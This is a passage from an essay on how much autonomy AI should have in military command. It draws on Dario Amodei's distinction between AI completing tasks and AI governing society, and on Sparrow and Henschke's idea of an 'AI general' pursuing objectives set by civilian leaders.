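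Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

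Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his complaint that the reporting had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end. His examples of such tasks, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought more autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives. On governing, he wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by its reporting.

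The distinction is a good one, but military command includes decisions on both sides of it, and lives depend on both kinds. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination, can easily tell whether the car has reached it, and can ask to get out on the way. Moving 200 trucks to a port by Tuesday is a task in the same sense, and so is shooting down missiles headed for a city. Deciding how many people to kill to make another government negotiate is much closer to governing. Citizens disagree about whether the aim is worth the deaths, and most of the people who would die have no vote.

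Sparrow draws a similar line in Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast recorded about a year after the minotaur article. He thinks "Win this war" is the wrong level of decision to give to AI. He imagines a soldier at a checkpoint telling local people that a computer sent him there, and expects them to take it badly. Henschke expects civilians to distrust an invading army if they believe AI makes its strategic decisions, even if the army obeys every law of war. Both are predictions, and Henschke allows that attitudes may change as people get used to AI. But an occupying army that loses people's trust may face more resistance and more deaths, so a plan's legitimacy can affect its results.

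Sparrow and Henschke's article offers a way to combine the two, in which civilian leaders would set the war's objectives and an AI general would pursue them. That would leave governing to humans if leaders could settle their aims before seeing a plan, but they often learn what they want from the plan. Suppose a government decides to retake a lost province, and the best available plan would kill 40,000 people. The government may then decide that the province is not worth 40,000 lives and open negotiations. Software that measured success by territory would count this as an override that lost the war, even though the forecast was accurate and the government had used it properly. If generals and ministers were blamed for avoidable deaths every time they rejected a plan, they would have a strong reason to go ahead with a war just after learning that it would kill too many people.
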